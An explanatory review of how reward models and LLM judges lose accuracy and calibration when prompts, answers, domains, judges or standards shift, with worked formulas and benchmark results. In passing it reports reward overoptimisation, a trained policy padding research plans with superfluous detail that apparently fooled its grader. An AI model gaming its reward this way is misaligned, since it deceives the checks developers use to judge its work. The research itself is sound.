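# How reliable learned reward signals are when tasks change, and what grounding them in real outcomes achieves

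## What is a learned reward signal, and what can shift under it?

A learned reward signal is a score that one trained model, the *learned evaluator*, gives to the output of another, the *policy*. Developers use these scores to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and to grade them afterwards. Some tasks do not need learned scores, because a program can run unit tests on code or compare the last line of a calculation with the known result. These checks require a specification or a reference answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe learned scoring as the substitute where such answers are missing, expensive or hard to verify. In open-ended tasks, such as writing a research plan, a short story or medical advice, a response can be good in many different ways and there is no answer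 key.

### The training loop

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write research plans. An LLM extracted a research goal from each of a set of published papers, along with criteria that a good plan should meet, and a second LLM cut each list of criteria to ten. One goal is to automatically improve the documentation that language models read before they use software tools. Its criteria include requirements that the method run without manual work, handle a large number of tools, and have a rule for when to stop editing. The policy receives only the goal, while the evaluator also receives the criteria, which makes grading a plan easier than writing one.

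Training then repeats a short cycle. The policy, a model called Qwen3-30B, writes eight plans for one goal. A frozen copy of the same model, taken before training started, reads each plan and counts a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. The reward is

reward = (criteria met ÷ criteria listed) − penalty

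where the penalty is 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or lacks the required formatting tags, and 0 otherwise. A 600-word plan that meets seven of its ten criteria earns 0.7. An 800-word plan that meets nine earns −0.1. A reinforcement learning algorithm compares the eight rewards and adjusts the policy so that the better-scoring plans become more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. Then the cycle moves on to another goal. The machine-learning part of the training data has 6,872 of them.

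The policy learns about quality only through the score, because no researcher reads the plans and nobody runs an experiment in this loop.

### Kinds of evaluator

In the classic version of the loop, the evaluator is a *reward model*, a model that scores an answer with a single number. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled, train the reward model on these preferences, and then train the policy to raise the reward model's score.

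The Bradley-Terry formula connects the labels to the scores. Write R(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that answer y₀ is better than answer y₁ is then

P(y₀ better than y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

If two short stories written to the same prompt have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives the first story a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, of being the better one. If the human labelled the first story as better, the training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled winner) is about 0.37. If the human chose the second story, the loss is about 1.17, and training adjusts the scores more.

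Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same probability as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. As Liu and colleagues note, the training objective constrains only differences, so a score of 1.2 means only that a story ranks above one that scores 0.4, not that it is good. Since each training comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, the formula doesn't force scores to be comparable across prompts.

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. It usually writes a critique and then gives a verdict or a number, and a developer can apply it to a new task by rewriting its instructions. A *rubric reward* is a score computed from a judge's verdicts on a written list of criteria, like the one for research plans above. The list makes the standard visible, but the policy gets no reward for meeting an important requirement that the list omits.

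A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only its end. Some developers train it to predict whether a step is correct, and others train it to estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from there. These scores can differ because a correct step doesn't always improve the odds of success. Developers can use step scores as a *shaped reward*, which is extra reward given along the way to speed up learning. Most work on these models is in mathematics, where a known final answer helps to produce the labels.

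A developer can use any of these evaluators without training the policy at all. In *best-of-N*, the policy produces N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself, usually with a brake. Wolf and colleagues write the reward with this brake, the KL penalty, as

reward = R(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a certain story 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the story loses 0.3 from its score. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

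Developers want the penalty because the score they optimise, the *proxy reward*, only stands in for a better measure of quality, the *gold reward*. Hard training can raise the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. But the penalty can also reduce performance. Goel and colleagues found that a small policy met 29.7% of criteria without the penalty and 23.3% with it, according to a stronger outside grader, so they switched it off. In their main run, scores from the policy's own grader kept rising after about step 120 while the outside grader's scores began to diverge, and they kept the version from step 100.

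### Five kinds of shift

An evaluator learns from one set of prompts and answers and then scores another. The difference between the two sets is a distribution shift. For open-ended work, it helps to broaden the term to include changes in the evaluator itself and in people's idea of a good answer.

*New prompts* are requests that the evaluator's data did not cover. For example, a reward model trained on requests for ghost stories may have to score replies to requests for political satire. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls this *prompt shift* and gives the example of a developer who trains a reward model on prompts from some domains and then uses it to label answers to prompts from others.

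With *new answers*, the prompts stay the same but the answers change, either because another model wrote them or because training has altered the policy. The reward model learned from the untrained policy's answers, and Wolf and colleagues point out that a policy optimised against it soon writes answers unlike any in that data. In the research-plan experiment, later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the grader.

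The two shifts usually occur together, but an experimenter can separate them. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model for English summaries by translating either the source texts or the summaries into French, Spanish and German. Translating the summaries reduced the model's accuracy more than translating the source texts did. They acknowledge that translation only roughly approximates the shifts that occur in practice, and they tested only one small reward model.

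A *new domain* changes both the prompts and the answers, and often part of what counts as a good answer. For example, an evaluator trained on machine-learning plans might learn to score plans higher if they include a quick, cheap trial run. In a clinical study, the same proposal might expose patients to a treatment for no useful result, even though the plan's wording may be similar to that of the plans the evaluator learned from.

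A *changed judge* is a change in the system that scores the answers, while the prompts, answers and standards stay the same. Many companies use a judge hosted by an outside provider, which may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) explains that a falling score may then mean either that the product got worse or that the judge now scores differently. To tell these apart, Li starts with an *anchor set*, a fixed set of items with frozen human labels that the current judge rescores regularly. Changes in the product cannot affect those items, so a drift in their scores points to a change in the judge.

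How much a routine update can matter is clear from Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, who had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same frozen machine-learning proposals. They describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

where z stands for the judge's impressions of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight on each criterion, b for a general offset, and g for the step that turns the total into a number on the scale. A change in b moves every score in the same direction and keeps the order, so a simple correction repairs it. A change in w makes some proposals trade places, and no correction applied to the old scores can undo that. If g goes flat, the judge stops telling proposals apart.

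The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly made the judge more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations, yet 37% of the top-30% selection changed. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so a person skimming its comments would not have noticed the problem. On a set of code-review items, the updated judge could still separate good from bad. Zhang and Yang's three updates of mid-sized models are too few to show how common such collapses are, but their results rule out the popular assumption that a newer judge is simply stricter.

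The last kind of shift, *changed standards*, happens in people. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. In the study, nine participants graded LLM outputs to build automatic checks. Two of them began by failing any output that listed an entity that was not a proper noun. After reading more outputs, both wanted to accept lists in which most entities were proper nouns. Although they needed criteria to grade the outputs, they had to discover those criteria through grading.

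Some of the change in people's judgments is inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included repeats of the same six cases. Participants changed their answer to a repeated case about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved many trade-offs. Models trained on the less stable participants' answers predicted those participants' choices less accurately over time. An evaluator trained on such labels learns from both changes of mind and noise, and a developer cannot distinguish the two using the labels alone.

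Rewriting the rubric to match a new standard may not be enough either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations with answers by Gemma and LLaMA, kept the answers fixed, and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% of those with LLaMA. Another model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked them qualitatively by hand, faulty reversals may explain some of the shortfall. They would have to be very common to explain most of it.

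### Changed inputs and changed relations

Statisticians divide these cases into *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance that any particular input is good stays the same, and *conditional shift*, where that chance changes. When a broader range of users sends in new prompts, the shift is mostly covariate. A change of standards is conditional shift, since the same story that passed last year now fails.

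A learned evaluator compresses a whole text into one score, so the relation between score and quality can change even when the standard for judging texts stays the same. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to any plan that looks thorough. Before training, 80 of every 100 such plans are sound and 20 are padded. The policy then learns to pad its plans, and only 40 of every 100 plans that score 0.8 are sound. An expert would judge each plan exactly as before, so only the inputs have changed, but a plan that scores 0.8 is now half as likely to be sound. A developer who accepts every plan scoring 0.8 or above will notice that more of them are unsound but won't be able to identify the cause.

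The type of shift determines which repairs can work. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that under pure covariate shift, a developer can in principle estimate performance on the new inputs from old labelled examples by giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. This requires the old data to contain such examples, so it fails if nobody had yet written a padded plan. Under conditional shift, reweighting does not help because the old labels reflect a relation between inputs and labels that no longer holds.

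A developer also cannot tell what has shifted from new prompts, answers and scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without labels or further assumptions, two situations can look identical, and any method will then be badly miscalibrated in at least one of them. This need for labels makes a changed judge easier to handle than a changed standard. If only the judge has changed, the old human labels are still valid and the new judge can rescore the old items, but if the standard has changed, those labels are no longer valid.

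### Measures of a good evaluator

Suppose an evaluator scores eight research plans, two for each of four goals, and an expert accepts one plan from each pair.

| Goal | Plan | Score | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | accept |
| 1 | B | 0.7 | reject |
| 2 | C | 0.8 | accept |
| 2 | D | 0.3 | reject |
| 3 | E | 0.6 | reject |
| 3 | F | 0.4 | accept |
| 4 | G | 0.2 | accept |
| 4 | H | 0.1 | reject |

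*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher score. The evaluator is right on goals 1, 2 and 4 and wrong on goal 3, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also compares plans for different goals. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted plan scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. The four accepted and four rejected plans make 16 pairs, and the accepted plan scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 0.69. This is lower than the pairwise accuracy partly because plan G scores higher than the rejected plan for its own goal but lower than rejected plans for other goals. A reward model trained only on comparisons within a prompt can easily show this pattern.

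Pairwise accuracy and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. The *Brier score* treats each score as a probability and averages the squared distance from the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. Plan A contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and plan B contributes 0.7² = 0.49. The average over all eight is 0.25, and lower is better. If the evaluator halved every score, the order would not change, so pairwise accuracy and AUROC would stay the same, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.29.

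*Expected calibration error* (ECE) asks whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. An evaluator is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.8 turn out to be good about 80% of the time. To estimate the error, one sorts the answers into bins by score and computes

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share of good answers in the bin|

Splitting the plans at a score of 0.5 gives two bins of four, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.25. The expert accepted half the plans in each bin, so the average score differs from the acceptance rate by 0.25 in both, and the ECE is 0.25.

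An evaluator that gave every plan a score of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero on this table, even though its scores would not distinguish between plans. Its Brier score would be 0.25, no worse than the Brier score of the evaluator in the table. Afrin and Shihab treat ECE as a secondary measure partly to keep such uninformative scorers from looking strong. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and is noisy in small samples.

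A reward model's calibration is about comparisons between answers instead of single answers. LeVine and colleagues define the model's confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability of the higher-scoring answer. For the two stories in the example, that confidence was 0.69. A calibrated reward model would pick the better story in about 69% of pairs with that confidence.

### Grounding and its price

*Grounding* means checking or retraining an evaluator against human labels or real outcomes that it did not produce. This independence is essential because a test is circular if the same family of judges supplies the training reward and grades the result, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns. Adding more judges does not help if they share a weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes how stacked layers of LLM judges can agree with one another while drifting from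 human judgment, for instance by rewarding fluency over accuracy.

The natural ground truth for a research plan is the result of carrying it out. Goel and colleagues considered this infeasible for open-ended goals and used expert opinion instead. They recruited 25 experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained policy for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes allotted per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. They could do this only once, at the end of the project and in one field, and relied on LLM graders for medical research and for recent preprints in other sciences.

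The experts preferred the trained policy's plans in 70% of comparisons, which is good evidence that this loop improved something real. But their preferences don't measure outcomes, and even when asked which plan would lead to better results, they could only forecast. The study also compared the experts with a cheaper source of labels, a jury of three leading LLMs working from the same guidelines. The jury's agreement with the expert consensus was 0.297 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough to compare two models over many plans, but too little to trust the jury's verdict on any one plan.

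*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) gives cost as the main reason for the move from human to automated feedback, and the research-plan figures support this. An expert comparison takes 45 minutes, so making one for each of the 6,872 training goals would take more than 5,000 hours. The policy would keep changing during that time, and the experts would end up comparing plans that it no longer writes. For this reason, some developers periodically retrain their evaluators on fresh labels.

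## How much accuracy do evaluators lose on new prompts, answers and domains?

An evaluator can become less accurate even if no policy is training against it. To measure the loss, experimenters keep the evaluator fixed, change the texts it scores, and compare its agreement with human preferences before and after. The translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues was an early measurement of this kind, and the table shows the size of the loss.

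| Source texts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| translated | translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The reward model started 22 points above chance and lost about a third of that margin in the last condition, mostly because of the translated summaries. When only the source texts changed, accuracy fell slightly but calibration improved slightly.

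Translation can't be varied by degree, so LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the English texts by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing different proportions of the words. Light scrambling of the summaries reduced the model's accuracy faster than its confidence, which left it overconfident. Under heavy scrambling its confidence also fell sharply, and its calibration was better than on clean text. The riskiest summaries were therefore those that still looked fairly normal, including the translated ones, which had about the same effect as scrambling 15% of the words. The results for heavy scrambling are harder to interpret, because the better of two summaries may no longer be better once both are nonsense.

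Scrambling the source texts reduced accuracy less than expected, even when a text consisted of random words. The reward model was apparently choosing based largely on the summaries alone.

The same study adapted a detector for unfamiliar inputs from work on classifiers. It computes an energy score from the two rewards,

S = −log(exp R(x, y₀) + exp R(x, y₁))

and treats a high S, which means low rewards, as a sign that the pair is unlike the training data. For two stories with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, S is −1.57. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.73 for translated summaries, 0.63 for translated source texts and 0.77 for both, which is too weak to flag individual pairs reliably. A likely reason is that scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would satisfy Bradley-Terry training equally well, yet S would then be −11.57 and the pair would look far more familiar.

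### Implicit reward models

Some developers do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the policy itself on the preference pairs, and the trained policy then implies a score for any answer:

R(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

This is the expression from the KL penalty, now serving as the reward. An answer scores highly if training has made it more probable.

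*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compared these implicit reward models with ordinary ones, using base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on pairs from five others. The ordinary model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on new pairs from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. On those datasets, the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

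Implicit reward models also did worse in two controlled tests, one that moved from Reddit posts to news articles and one that kept the prompts but used answers from another model. This is possibly because an implicit score depends on how well the model can write the preferred answer, which may be harder than telling two answers apart. A developer who tested both kinds of reward model only on held-out pairs from the training source would have seen no reason to prefer either.

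Later comparisons have tended to set evaluators that output only a score against evaluators that write out their reasoning first.

### Creative writing

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested both kinds on pairs of texts that differ mainly in taste. The WritingPreferenceBench benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, from functional documents to poetry. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed those with factual errors, bad grammar or clear departures from the prompt, and trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the ratings differed by at least one point, and the texts were not too different in length.

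Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing. Reward models reach about 95% on the more objective parts of RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, but that figure comes from different tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. The study behind the 52.7% figure reports no accuracy for a fresh human annotator on the same pairs, and some of the gap may reflect disagreement about taste.

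The average across the four models also needs careful interpretation. RM-Mistral-7B reached 62.6% on the English pairs, clearly above chance in a sample of 1,200. AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, so its poor results on fiction are no surprise. Its English results are identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in all eight genres, which suggests a copying error, but even if one of the two actually scored 70%, the average would rise only to 55.6%.

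The three reward models that reason before scoring averaged 64.6% across English and Chinese, about 12 points above the 52.7% average for score-only models. Only one of them did well: RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Ying and colleagues use the 81.8% to represent reasoning models in their comparison with the 52.7%.

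Accuracy also varied widely by genre. The lowest result for any reward model was 18.2%, for AceMath-7B on Chinese poetry, and the highest was 92%, for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on English poetry. Both probably rest on very few pairs, since 2 correct out of 11 and 23 out of 25 would give these percentages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of 14 LLM judges in the study, agreed with the annotators on 80.2% of Chinese fiction pairs but only 44.9% of Chinese promotional writing pairs. Small samples are unlikely to explain this difference, because the two genres cover 24 of the benchmark's 51 categories.

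*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used a different source of labels and found much higher accuracy. It paired stories that people had posted on Reddit in reply to writing prompts, and took the story with more upvotes as the better one. It kept a pair only if the winner was the newer story, which had had less time to collect votes. The study trained reward models on 43,827 pairs from before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 later ones. The best reward model agreed with the votes 78% of the time. Among LLM judges without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, while small open models reached 56–60%.

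The 14 LLM judges on WritingPreferenceBench averaged only 53.9% accuracy. LitBench's stories by Reddit users probably differ more obviously in quality than WritingPreferenceBench's filtered texts by leading language models, which would make LitBench the easier test.

Fein and colleagues then tested the trained reward model on new stories that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote for 40 of the prompts. Forty-six crowdworkers compared the stories that the model rated best and worst for each prompt. They chose the story it rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

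This should have been an easy test, because the reward model had ranked one story in each pair near the top and the other near the bottom. The 57% and the 78% are not directly comparable, since individual readers' choices vary more than vote totals. Still, much of the reward model's skill apparently did not carry over from human stories to stories by language models, which it would have to score in training.

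### Long reports and safety judgments

Most tests of LLM judges use answers of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, built LongJudgeBench, a set of 1,944 cases with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. The cases include research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews, all with expert verdicts. They tested eight judges in four set-ups: without aids, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both. Accuracy averaged 56.4% over the 32 combinations, and the best reached 67.4%. These figures are slightly better than they look, because some tasks also require the judge to predict ties, which puts the accuracy of guessing below 50%.

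Judges' accuracy tended to fall as outputs got longer on only three of the six datasets. The kind of task made a larger difference. Judges averaged 67% when checking whether a final answer was correct and 65% on plain-text research reports, but 50% on medical reviews and 45% on more realistic reports that kept their original layout, tables and figures. They averaged 58% on creative writing, but those pairs come from WritingPreferenceBench, so this result is not independent evidence.

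Reference material and rubrics helped judges where they provided something definite to check. Reference material raised accuracy on the answer-checking task from 55% to 82%, and a rubric raised it on the plain-text reports from 55% to 71%. But rubrics made the judges worse on medical reviews.

Accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges against human labels for 6,642 outputs from attempts to make language models produce harmful content. With plain harmful requests, one judge's accuracy was 45% on outputs by Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on outputs by Gemma-27B. Accuracy also varied by type of harm and by request. The judges averaged 57% across all 100 requests and 70% on the 41 they handled best. People labelled only outputs that another judge had flagged as harmful, so these figures are a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use, but the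 differences between models and between requests are still informative.

### Shortcuts, neglected prompts and wrong reasons

The most common explanation for such losses is that evaluators learn shortcuts: they reward features, such as length and formatting, that correlate with quality in the training data. When the prompts or answers change, those features may no longer correlate with quality, but the evaluator still rewards them.

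*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly reward models and LLM judges favour these features. These evaluators preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of comparisons and the more verbose one in 60.1%. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations overall, and in more than half of those that tested vague wording or jargon. The study links these preferences to patterns in popular reward models' training data.

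A reward model trained on the Reddit stories can easily learn to favour length. Before Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. When they trained a small reward model on about a million unbalanced pairs, its accuracy levelled off at 70% on the balanced test set, and it chose the longer story in most cases. The same model did better when trained on the balanced training set, which was less than a twentieth of the size.

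An evaluator can give a long report a high score because it looks thorough. Chen, Dong and colleagues describe a user who asked how to simulate an external electric field on a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it covered general methods and only a few sentences addressed the orientation problem. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

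Which model wrote an answer can also affect how an evaluator scores it. *CHARM* (2025) found that widely used reward models favour the answers of particular models, and corrected this bias with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models slightly prefer text by the model from which they were built. An evaluator with this kind of bias will make different errors whenever a new model supplies the answers.

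In *DARM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine a different fault, neglect of the prompt. If one story in a training pair is fluent and the other is full of grammatical errors, the fluent story would win under almost any prompt, so the reward model can fit the label without using the prompt. They found that training on many such pairs leads the model to ignore the prompt and makes it less accurate. They add a term to the training objective that increases the mutual information between prompt and score for a given answer, so that the score depends more on the request. A good ghost story, for example, should score well when the prompt asks for a ghost story and badly when it asks for political satire. They report more accurate scores on both familiar and shifted data.

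Prompt neglect would explain why random source texts did so little harm to LeVine and colleagues' reward model, but it is not universal. How much a reward model uses the prompt depends heavily on its training data. One part of Malik and colleagues' benchmark sets an on-topic answer against three that respond to slightly different questions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Reward models built on the same base model picked the on-topic answer 71% of the time after training on one preference dataset and 94% after training on another.

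An evaluator may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and accuracy alone does not show when this happens. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained evaluators of 4 and 8 billion parameters to list the differences between two answers, mark the ones that matter, turn those into criteria, and then choose an answer. They counted a correct verdict as spurious if the stated reasons did not match a reference list for that pair.

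Their training reward uses the same comparison:

reward = c · (s₁ + … + s_K) / K

Here c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, K is the number of reasons on the reference list, and each s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the evaluator's reasons match one reason on that list. If the list has four reasons and the evaluator finds two of them, with match scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the reward is 0.4 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Chen, Huang and colleagues compared this with a reward for correct verdicts alone.

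| Training | Accuracy on pairs with human agreement | Spurious verdicts | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 74.5% | 10.8% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| Then reward for verdicts | 75.1% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 71.8% |
| Then reward for verdicts and reasons | 77.7% | 4.6% | 86.1% | 76.1% |

Rewarding only the verdicts doubled the share of spurious verdicts. It also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to catch reward models that judge by style. Accuracy rose slightly on the other two tests, including RewardBench, so a developer who checked only RewardBench would have concluded that the training had worked.

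A language model wrote the reference reasons, and the last version of the evaluator had trained on similar ones, which partly explains its low rate of spurious verdicts. The RM-Bench result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the reference reasons.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness in training?

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 partly to test how well this works. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users, and each prompt usually comes with one good answer and three bad ones. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, since random guessing is right 25% of the time with four answers and 50% of the time with the original's two.

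The benchmark predicted best-of-N performance well. A fixed policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. Most of the tasks were in areas such as mathematics, code and factual questions, where answers are easy to check, so the correlation may not hold for open-ended work.

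The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The policy began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models gave weak results, but those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 all produced about equally good policies. These policies roughly matched a version trained on the same preference data with DPO, which scored 60.3. So although implicit reward models generalise less well as evaluators, DPO can still produce a policy about as good as one trained with an explicit reward model.

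Two groups of reward models did much worse when used to train a policy than their benchmark scores suggested. The first group was trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from Tulu 3. The second was trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. The mismatch in starting model hurt performance most, and the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

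Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in later training is enough to cause problems. The PPO experiments covered only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so they do not show what happens with a reward model from another model family. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

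It is unclear why the mismatch matters so much. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training depends on the spread of scores as well as their order. A reward model can rank a policy's answers correctly but give them nearly equal scores, which leaves reinforcement learning little signal to learn from. The PPO experiments did not test whether this explains the failures.

An evaluator can also score well overall but be weak in a particular domain. Chen, Huang and colleagues report RM-Bench scores of 72.4 for the DeepSeek-based 7B version of RM-R1 and 70.2 for the Qwen2.5-based one. The difference is due mostly to mathematics. On English creative writing, Ying and colleagues found that the DeepSeek-based version scored only 56.8%, while the Qwen2.5-based version scored 81.8%.

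### Domain training and reasoning

Training on examples from the new domain can recover some of the lost accuracy. On the Reddit stories, domain-trained reward models with as few as 1 billion parameters outperformed the best general-purpose judge. Malik and colleagues saw similar effects with two general preference datasets. One helped more with safety and staying on topic, and the other helped more with factual accuracy. Combining them gave a better average than either alone for every base model tested with all three options. But domain training requires labels, and expert comparisons of research plans cost far more than Reddit votes.

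The evidence on whether reasoning helps evaluators is mixed. The high accuracy of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on creative writing and the gains from rewarding sound reasons suggest that it does. A small preliminary test in *CHARM* also found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning were less biased towards particular models' answers.

However, the accuracy of Fein and colleagues' evaluator fell from 78% to 72% when they trained it to write out its reasoning before choosing. Among the LLM judges that Ying and colleagues tested, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy. OpenAI's o3 reached 48.1% on the English pairs, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, reached 68.7%. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' tests on long outputs, switching on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode lowered its average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%.

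How the evaluators were trained may explain some of the disagreement. Chen, Huang and colleagues rewarded their evaluator for finding the differences that decide a comparison. Fein and colleagues trained theirs to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, and most of the general-purpose judges had no special training for the task. Reasoning may help mainly when the reasons are checked during training, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

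A stronger general model is not always a better judge either. On the long outputs, GPT-5.2 averaged 48% accuracy over the four set-ups, compared with 58% for the older Qwen3-32B without thinking. Part of the problem was that GPT-5.2 was sensitive to the order of the texts. When Chen, Dong and colleagues swapped the two texts in pairs of medical reviews, it picked the same position as before in 56% of cases.

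## Why can a judge rank well while its probabilities fail?

Most of the tests so far measure whether an evaluator scores the better of two answers higher, which depends only on the order of its scores. An evaluator can get the order right and still give scores that are too high or too low. Those errors matter to a developer who accepts every research plan that scores above 0.8, or sends everything below 0.5 to a human reviewer.

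Suppose that, in a familiar field, experts accept 90% of the plans that a judge scores at 0.9 and 60% of those it scores at 0.6, but in a new field they accept only 50% and 20%. Experts still accept the higher-scoring plans more often, by the same 30 percentage points, but both probabilities are too high by 0.4. A developer who accepts plans scored at 0.9 would expect one in ten to be bad, when in fact half are.

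Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers who use LLM judges rely on calibrated confidence without verifying the calibration. Checking it requires a confidence score and a correctness verdict for each example, and most benchmarks already supply both.

### Recalibration maps

The usual repair leaves the evaluator alone and passes its scores through a simple function fitted on labelled examples. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several such maps on image and text classifiers. Two of them work on the log-odds of a score s, logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)), and convert the result back to a probability with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z):

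temperature scaling: q = σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: q = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. At T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. No temperature can move a score across 0.5, so temperature scaling cannot repair the example above, where 0.6 should become 0.2. Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset b. With a = 0.77 and b = −1.70, 0.9 becomes 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 0.2.

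The developer needs labels from the new field to find a and b. Labels from the old field would give a = 1 and b = 0, which would leave the judge's probabilities unchanged, because the judge was already calibrated there.

Both maps preserve the order of the scores as long as T and a are positive, so pairwise accuracy and AUROC stay the same. Recalibration therefore cannot fix a judge's poor ranking, and a stable AUROC after a shift is not evidence that the probabilities are still calibrated.

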